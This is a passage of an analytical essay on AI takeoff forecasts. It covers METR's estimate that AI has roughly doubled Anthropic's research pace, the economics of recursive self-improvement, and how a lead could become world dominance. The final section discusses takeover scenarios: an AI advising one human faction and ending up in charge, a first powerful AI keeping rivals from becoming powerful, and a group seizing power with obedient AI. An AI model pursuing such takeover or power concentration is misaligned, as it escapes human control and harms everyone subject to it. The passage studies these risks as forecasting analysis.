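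With median inputs, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took four months, five doublings would take 30 months, compared with 11 months at the rate in the older forecast. Ten doublings would take almost nine years, compared with 13 months. The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, which is based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on various tests.

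The full model gives shorter times than this calculation because the supply of chips keeps growing and AI keeps improving at coding. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with expanding the economy, and he expects this help to shorten the slower takeoffs in particular. He also thinks laboratories with a lot of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

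The group updated the model several times in 2026. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because measured time horizons were growing faster than the group had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to the simulation the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, in line with Davidson's earlier calculation about retraining.

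The forecasters still adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the August model allowed some takeoffs to last too long because it did not include faster chip production. He capped the time from an automated coder to AI that matches the top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, and gave the four options equal weight. He also gave a 25% chance that this period must last at least six months, since the model might be missing some steps in research. He chose these round numbers by judgement, and they affect the shortest and longest takeoffs, which people disagree about most.

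In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The main reason was METR's new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

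In the AI Futures Model, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be shorter. In the December version, 17% of all simulations accelerated at least as sharply as the older forecast's median case, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. One reason is that some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right. If AI arrives later, the world will have many more chips by then, and a takeoff could use all of them from the beginning.

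### Comparing the clocks

The following table gives each model's start and end points. For the AI Futures Model, it uses the December 2025 figures with Lifland's settings.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Central result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, whole economy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 2.9 years | 10th to 90th percentile: 0.8 to 12.5 years |
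| Full Takeoff Model, AI research only | AI could do 20% of software and chip research tasks | AI could do all of them | 4.3 years | 10th to 90th percentile: 1.6 to 14.6 years |
| Davidson's further guess | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Not simulated |
| GATE | No fixed start | AI could do all tasks | The year 2034, not a duration | Depends on the user's scenario |
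| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | After one year | More than 3 years' progress (60% chance) | More than 10 years' progress (20% chance) |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | More very short and very long takeoffs than in the AI Futures Model |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
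| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |

The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model both give central results of around three years, but for periods that only partly overlap. Davidson's period runs from the 20% mark to AI that matches human professionals, while the AI Futures Model's runs from an automated coder to superintelligence. Adding Davidson's guess for the final stage gives a total of somewhat less than four years from the 20% mark to superintelligence. An automated coder might appear well after that mark, so Davidson's view could imply a faster takeoff than the AI Futures Model does.

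The first two rows show how much the length of the transition varies with the choice of measure, even within one model. Davidson's median is 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for AI research. The research transition can start much earlier because AI may have automated most AI research by the time it can do 20% of other work. The AI Futures Model shows a similar effect. It gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder, and a 38% chance of matching the older forecast's median of about a year when the count starts from the more capable superhuman coder.

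These differences are considerable, but they are small compared with the spread within each model. In the Full Takeoff Model, changing the milestones used to measure the transition lengthens the median by about half, while the 90th percentile is about 16 times the 10th. The AI 2027 forecast and its successor also give different lengths when both measure from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Most of the variation therefore comes from different assumptions about how fast AI will progress, particularly how quickly it will improve at research.

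### Can such models be trusted?

Many of the inputs have never been measured. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing just one of them could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last. METR's own model has only eight parameters and gives a date of about 2032 for 99% automation. The AI Futures Model's median settings gave a close date, December 2031, for a superhuman coder, so the extra detail made little difference to the central date at the time.

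The AI Futures Project accepts that only some of its model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It replies that people who forecast without a model also rely on guesses, but don't show them. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it on the group's website and see the new result. The August update reduced the model's dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

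This is a good defence of building models, but it doesn't make the probabilities reliable. As in Tadepalli's simulations, the probabilities depend on the ranges the forecasters chose for the inputs. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on when an automated coder will arrive. In December he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

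The group's history supports him. The December model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model had, and mistakes in the older model explain much of the difference. It left out diminishing returns to software research and the computing power that experiments need, and it incorrectly modeled the gradual increase in AI's help with research. The newer model then did not account for retraining time until August 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that there may be similar omissions nobody has noticed. Yet by November the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all. Correcting one error can move a forecast further from the truth if another error had been offsetting it.

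A second objection is that most of these models reduce AI's ability to a single number. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI becomes able to do tasks in a fixed order as effective compute grows. But an AI might be excellent at mathematics and poor at managing a long project, and more computing power might not fix this if the right training data were missing. Davidson lists the absence of data among his model's limitations. He also says it cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, although these abilities probably correlate with the economic milestones it does predict.

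The AI Futures Model goes further by separating coding from research taste. However, it converts ability at AI research only very roughly into general ability, which defines superintelligence. Its forecast is therefore better founded from automated coding to automated research than from there to superintelligence. Halstead also suggests that a lack of careful reasoning or alignment (whether an AI does what its developers intend) could limit progress even when an AI's technical skills are strong enough. Laboratories would get little benefit from an AI researcher whose results they couldn't trust.

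The simulations also leave out politics, though governments could restrict training, voters could oppose automation, and companies could agree to wait. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for this, and some of its forecasters assumed that nobody would intervene. Since August 2026, all its forecasts have described what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than mixing technical estimates with guesses about how much governments will slow progress.

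The reply is reasonable, but it changes how people should read the results. A 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder applies only if everyone goes as fast as they can, so the overall probability is lower if there is a substantial chance that someone will slow down. The August model can also help estimate the effect of a deliberate slowdown, because it explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs. Users can reduce the computing power available for AI development and see how much longer the transition takes.

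## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026 mainly because of new evidence about how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders had previously had to judge this from released models and what AI companies chose to publish. The new evidence came from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This is a large acceleration, but it doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips and more people.

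### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews at the company. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

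METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

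The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice the analysts made. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide.

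The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a constant rate of progress except for one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

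A few models can shift such estimates because each score is imprecise. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. The frontier of Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers more than seven months of progress.

The index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may make AI look more useful than it is. In a March 2026 study, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard automatic test. This gap would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant, but it would inflate the rate if AI were improving faster at passing tests than at doing useful work. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster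 by comparison. However, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

### How METR attributed the speedup to AI

Because ideas get harder to find, when a laboratory doubles its pace of progress, one of its inputs has probably grown faster than usual. METR is confident that this input was not computing power for training. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, but that growth had not sped up enough to explain the change.

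This finding weakens an explanation that had seemed plausible to outsiders. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four possible causes of an apparent jump in AI progress: chance, larger models, better training for long tasks, and AI that made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He thought chance and larger models were the most likely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can get some future progress early by building a much larger model, but it can't keep increasing the size at that rate.

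METR then had to judge how much of the remaining acceleration came from AI. It had data on how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, how efficient its training methods were, and which staff had contributed to which improvements. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

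The 80% is an informed judgement, not a measurement, since nobody could observe the same laboratory working without AI. It is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times its old level. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress about 1.2-fold if the total acceleration were 1.3-fold, and a little over twofold if it were threefold.

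METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is relevant to the disagreement about whether experiments need more chips. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

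### What Anthropic kept private

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

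Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He said that an explanation of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. If the unpublished methods work as well as METR's estimate suggests, his concern is serious. But it may make better evidence about a takeoff harder to publish, because the most informative evidence would also help competitors most.

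An earlier report from Anthropic shows why outside access matters. The public version, from August, put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

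Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Based on the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times, so a precise threshold of two can't do much to settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

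McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy. Anthropic could use that report to explain its reasoning, but the report could not replace an independent check if the same evidence stayed private.

### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reported that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

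METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and with little effort, and because a person's own productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a wider survey that month, METR warned that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions about their own work accurately. The 349 technical workers surveyed reported that AI raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

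Even an honest and careful person could give a misleading answer about how much AI speeds up their work, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher who used to make one chart a day might now make 12. If only the first two are worth having, the researcher gets much less than 12 times the value. METR therefore distinguishes between gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in the value of the work, which can differ greatly.

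Amdahl's law reduces the figure further. Suppose a researcher works 12 times as fast on tasks that make up 60% of the job, and no faster on the rest. The whole job then goes about 2.2 times as fast. If labour has a weight of 0.4 in research and computing power 0.6, as in the earlier example, research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. A sixfold gain on those tasks would already make the job twice as fast, so doubling the reported gain from six to 12 would speed up the job by only 11%.

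Other rough attempts to correct such figures also find smaller gains than the original figures suggest. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Its low-confidence guess was that AI helped about as much as if every employee worked 1.55 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimated that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on the extra code being worth as much as those assumptions imply.

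Experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they are hard to keep up to date. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. This result is weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026. When METR tried to repeat the study, so many developers were already using AI that the people willing to take part were no longer representative, and METR had to redesign the experiment.

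### How much of the research AI does itself

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the results.

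These figures measure who does the work, not how fast research moves. If AI writes 80% of the code but people spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing it, research may hardly speed up. And an AI that writes none of the final code could still save researchers months by warning them which experiments will fail.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

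Much of the progress has been on work with a known answer. 53AI's copy of *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in these tasks somebody else has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer.

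Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to original research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are far too few to show how often AI can do such work, and Anthropic's newest models are more capable than those in the study. The outcome fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI there speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In its November 2026 update on AI's research abilities,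 METR found that these abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, though models' judgement is still limited.

### A faster pace without a self-sustaining loop

AI can double a laboratory's pace of research without making further acceleration self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration sustains itself if one more unit of AI capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% and rising.

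The threshold depends on how quickly progress gets harder. If each unit of capability takes 15% more research than the one before, a laboratory with fixed chips and staff keeps a constant pace only if each unit also makes its research 15% more productive. If each unit makes research only 9% more productive, the next unit takes about 5.5% longer (1.15 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.055). After ten units, research is about 2.4 times as productive, but the next unit takes about four times as much research as the first, so the laboratory moves at less than 60% of its original pace.

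Real laboratories keep adding chips and staff, which can hide this slowdown. Suppose a laboratory gains one unit a month without help from AI, and its chips and staff grow just fast enough to maintain that pace. The following table shows the laboratory's pace after AI begins to help, as a multiple of the original, if each unit raises productivity by 9% or by 15%.

| Month | 9%, chips and staff keep growing | 9%, growth stops after month 12 | 15%, growth stops after month 12 |
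|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 36 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

In the first column, the pace doubles within a year even though the loop is well below the threshold. AI adds to the effect of the new chips and staff, and the pace eventually settles at about 2.6 times the original. When the chips and staff stop growing, progress slows, falling below its original pace within another year. At 15%, the pace holds steady without further additions, and above 15% it would keep rising.

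A loop that still depends on computing power is therefore consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. The supply of chips only had to keep growing, as it did, not grow faster than before. METR observed a laboratory in the situation shown in the first column, so its estimate can't directly show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

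The table simplifies by assuming that AI starts helping all at once and that the strength of the loop never changes. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and it would have to rise by only two-thirds to get from 9% to the 15% threshold. The threshold could also be lower than they estimate. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and if the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than Cunningham and colleagues assume, a weaker loop would be enough. Both numbers are uncertain, and the loop could already be above the threshold if 9% is somewhat too low and 15% somewhat too high.

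The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks an intelligence explosion is much further away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to become five to ten times stronger. One of his reasons was that scores on OpenAI's tests based on real research tasks had stayed flat while other benchmarks rose. If AI is improving mostly at well-specified tasks, a general index could rise quickly without much effect on the harder parts of research.

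Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%. If Naam's multiple refers to the same comparison, METR's results are also hard to reconcile with it. With chips and staff growing as in the table, a loop at a fifth of the required strength would speed up progress by at most about 25%, and one at a tenth by about 11%. METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up progress by about 70%. Only the low end of METR's range, a little over 20%, would fit a loop as weak as Naam describes.

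Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, but his objection about research tasks still partly holds. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, and it doesn't establish that AI is improving at the same rate at choosing research directions. Even with a present shortfall of five or ten times, though, the wait could be short. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in about two years and four months, and tenfold in about three years and four months. Nobody has published measurements over a long enough period to show how fast it is actually growing.

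## When a lead turns into dominance

A laboratory whose progress speeds up could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI, company or country with such an advantage might choose not to use it, out of caution or for moral reasons, or might try to use it and fail.

Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. Katja Grace (2014), summarizing his chapter on the subject in *Superintelligence 7*, explains that the leading project in some historical races was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The value of such a lead depends on how fast AI improves. If AI doubles in efficiency every six months, a project that is three months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If AI doubles in efficiency every month,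 the same lead makes it eight times as efficient, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Even if the rival has begun its own takeoff, it may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

### A constant three-month lead

Lead time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Suppose it stays at three months, and the leader's first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The table shows the ratio of the leader's AI efficiency to the follower's for the three growth exponents used earlier. The months count from the start of the leader's takeoff.

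| | Month 3 | Month 35 | Month 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings get faster (p = 1.2) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 24 |
| Doublings stay the same (p = 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Doublings get slower (p = 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In every row, the follower repeats the leader's progress three months later, but in the first row the leader achieves more and more in those three months. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. The leader's AI is less than twice as efficient as the follower's until about month 26, and then its advantage grows from 3.2-fold to 24-fold in eight months.

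A 24-fold advantage requires a great deal of room for improvement. By month 35, the leader's software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and by month 43 about 500,000 times. If existing chips allow only a thousandfold improvement, the leader stops at month 35 with a 3.2-fold advantage, and the follower catches up three months later. The leader would have to use its advantage quickly to gain something lasting. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI or several will end up in control, suggests that the first powerful AI would try to keep others from becoming powerful, and would probably succeed if they could not yet defend themselves.

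The number of chips matters too. At month 35, a follower with four times as many chips could run more AI researchers than the leader, so it would probably not stay three months behind for long.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could still turn into dominance in a soft takeoff, although giving rivals years to respond seems to make that much less likely. He pictured a soft takeoff as an industrial revolution running ten to a hundred times as fast as the original. He thought that a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to conquer the world for much of history, but that it plausibly has been since the Industrial Revolution. He inferred that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, to three years if progress were ten times as fast and about four months if it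 were a hundred times as fast.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so one AI project might have such a lead when takeoff begins and keep it for a few years. Kokotajlo also argued that no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to copy from. He thought a company in a soft takeoff, by contrast, would have to guard its ideas for only a few years.

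The historical argument that a technological lead brings dominance is open to doubt. One reader imagined moving the Germany of 1939 back to 1910. Its tanks would have outclassed any army of the time, but they would soon have run out of fuel because the trade that supplied Germany in 1939 didn't yet exist. The leader in an AI takeoff could have a similar problem if it depended on its rivals for chips or machinery.

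Readers of Grace's summary also argued about how a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires in the 16th century. Some attributed the conquests largely to European diseases and to local rebels who joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

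Within months of publishing the argument, Kokotajlo noticed a different flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader knows 90 ideas that its rival doesn't. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to catch up. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the rival finds 300 a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

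Whether the leader can get that many depends on where its progress comes from. In Kokotajlo's model, a project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader adds ideas faster than its rivals, but its lead in years stays constant. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table above describes this case.

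If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries also speed up the follower. The leader's advantage in capability still grows slightly, but the follower takes much less time to reach the leader's current level.

Kokotajlo's historical standard for dominance is a lead of about 30 years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. A project that starts three years ahead has a tenth of that, and it can gain the rest during takeoff only by producing a large share of all progress itself and keeping it secret. He concluded that if the leader contributes only a small share, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the 20th century.

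One reader thought that the post's central claim still held after this correction. Kokotajlo agreed that dominance was still possible, but said the flaw overturned his main argument and led to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more projects share in a takeoff, the harder it is for any of them to keep a lead. He still guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The review gives no calculation for the 30%.

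### What lengthens or shortens a lead

A project's research lengthens its lead only if the project progresses faster than its rivals. If the leader improves twice as fast as the follower, a three-month lead becomes a 15-month lead after a year, measured at the follower's pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compares the company with its own past, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from other laboratories. Rankings of public models can also understate a lead because they leave out unreleased models.

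Kokotajlo's review names several ways a leader could keep progressing faster than its rivals. Being known as the leader attracts talent and investment, and a popular product supplies more data. Large companies also often slow their competitors, for instance by lobbying for regulations that make it harder to enter the market. A secret project would lack some of these advantages. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, points out that the best researchers want to join the most advanced project, but they must first know about its work.

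A company that keeps its inventions secret instead of selling them also earns less, and a rival that sells its own may eventually outspend it. But if the leader rents out its AI, rivals with enough money can use that AI to help build a competitor. *Paths to singleton* therefore predicts that projects will stay close together if renting out AI is the most profitable strategy. At some point the leader might stop maximising its income and use all its AI for its own research. It could then pull ahead very quickly, while rivals that had relied on renting its AI would lose their best research tool.

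Rivals can also imitate the leader without buying anything, because it is easier to repeat a method that is known to work than to find one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power per answer, and that graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. If a company sells access to its model, others can train their own models on its outputs.

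Theft could remove most of a lead at once. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China might steal the weights of a leading American model, which are the numbers that training produces. But a stolen model goes out of date. In the accelerating case in the table, a thief with a one-month-old copy at month 43 would be behind by a factor of 3.7 instead of 24. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model.

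Leaks may become rarer when AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay argues that no human employees would then know the important secrets, and a human spy couldn't get a job in a company staffed by AIs. They also expect the leader's AI to be much better than its rivals' at preventing cyberattacks. All this assumes that the company can trust its AIs not to leak anything.

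A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as the technology, because they depend on people and institutions. If rivals always need three months to learn a secret, the leader stays three months ahead while more and more progress fits into those months. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the tendency of faster progress everywhere to shorten leads.

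### One company, one country or many

Who can keep a lead also depends on whether takeoff comes mainly from better software, better chips or making more chips. Better software favours a single company because it is the easiest of the three to keep in-house. Forethought suggests that the first company to automate AI research could gain a temporary lead from a burst of progress, then secure it by buying most of the world's computing power for AI. The company could afford this because its better systems would attract investors and get more out of each chip.

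A company that needs more or better chips depends on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to sell. If takeoff also requires a huge expansion of factories and power stations, a company would need the support of at least one large country. Forethought thinks China could come to produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

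A country might then become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the rest. This could happen if AI and robots turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so that larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. For example, if each economy's yearly growth rate in percent is a tenth of its current output, an economy with an output of 60 starts out growing at 6% a year, and one with an output of 40 starts at 4%.

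| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one and stays about eight years behind, but the gap between them grows enormously, as it did with the two cars.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that, and Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States alone to that level. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would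 give the United States about 70%.

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would lose output. In Forethought's example, a sudden break reduces output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader still produces more than half of the world's output, and it soon recovers if its economy doubles every few months or weeks. It could also avoid most of the loss by ending trade gradually.

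Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Suppose American AI can design excellent robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make a lot of money by directing production in, say, Germany. German factories would then have the robots and could use them to build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

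Forethought thinks such an effort is most likely to come from an American-led bloc that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought sees existing export controls on AI chips as a first step. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Forethought doesn't find this very reassuring, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

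Even an enormous economic lead could be temporary, since followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. A country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and if a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the sun's remaining energy, it would keep that share even after its rivals matched its technology.

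To dominate the world economy, a single company would have to grow much faster than Forethought expects soon after AI reaches human level. Forethought estimates that the world's productive equipment and buildings are worth about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of this stock and then had nine months before it lost its monopoly on the best AI, its holdings would have to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. At the yearly doubling Forethought expects, this would take nine years. Forethought considers such dominance unlikely, but it later raised its estimate of the probability because a company might have AI much better than human level by the time it started building.

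### Turning capability into power

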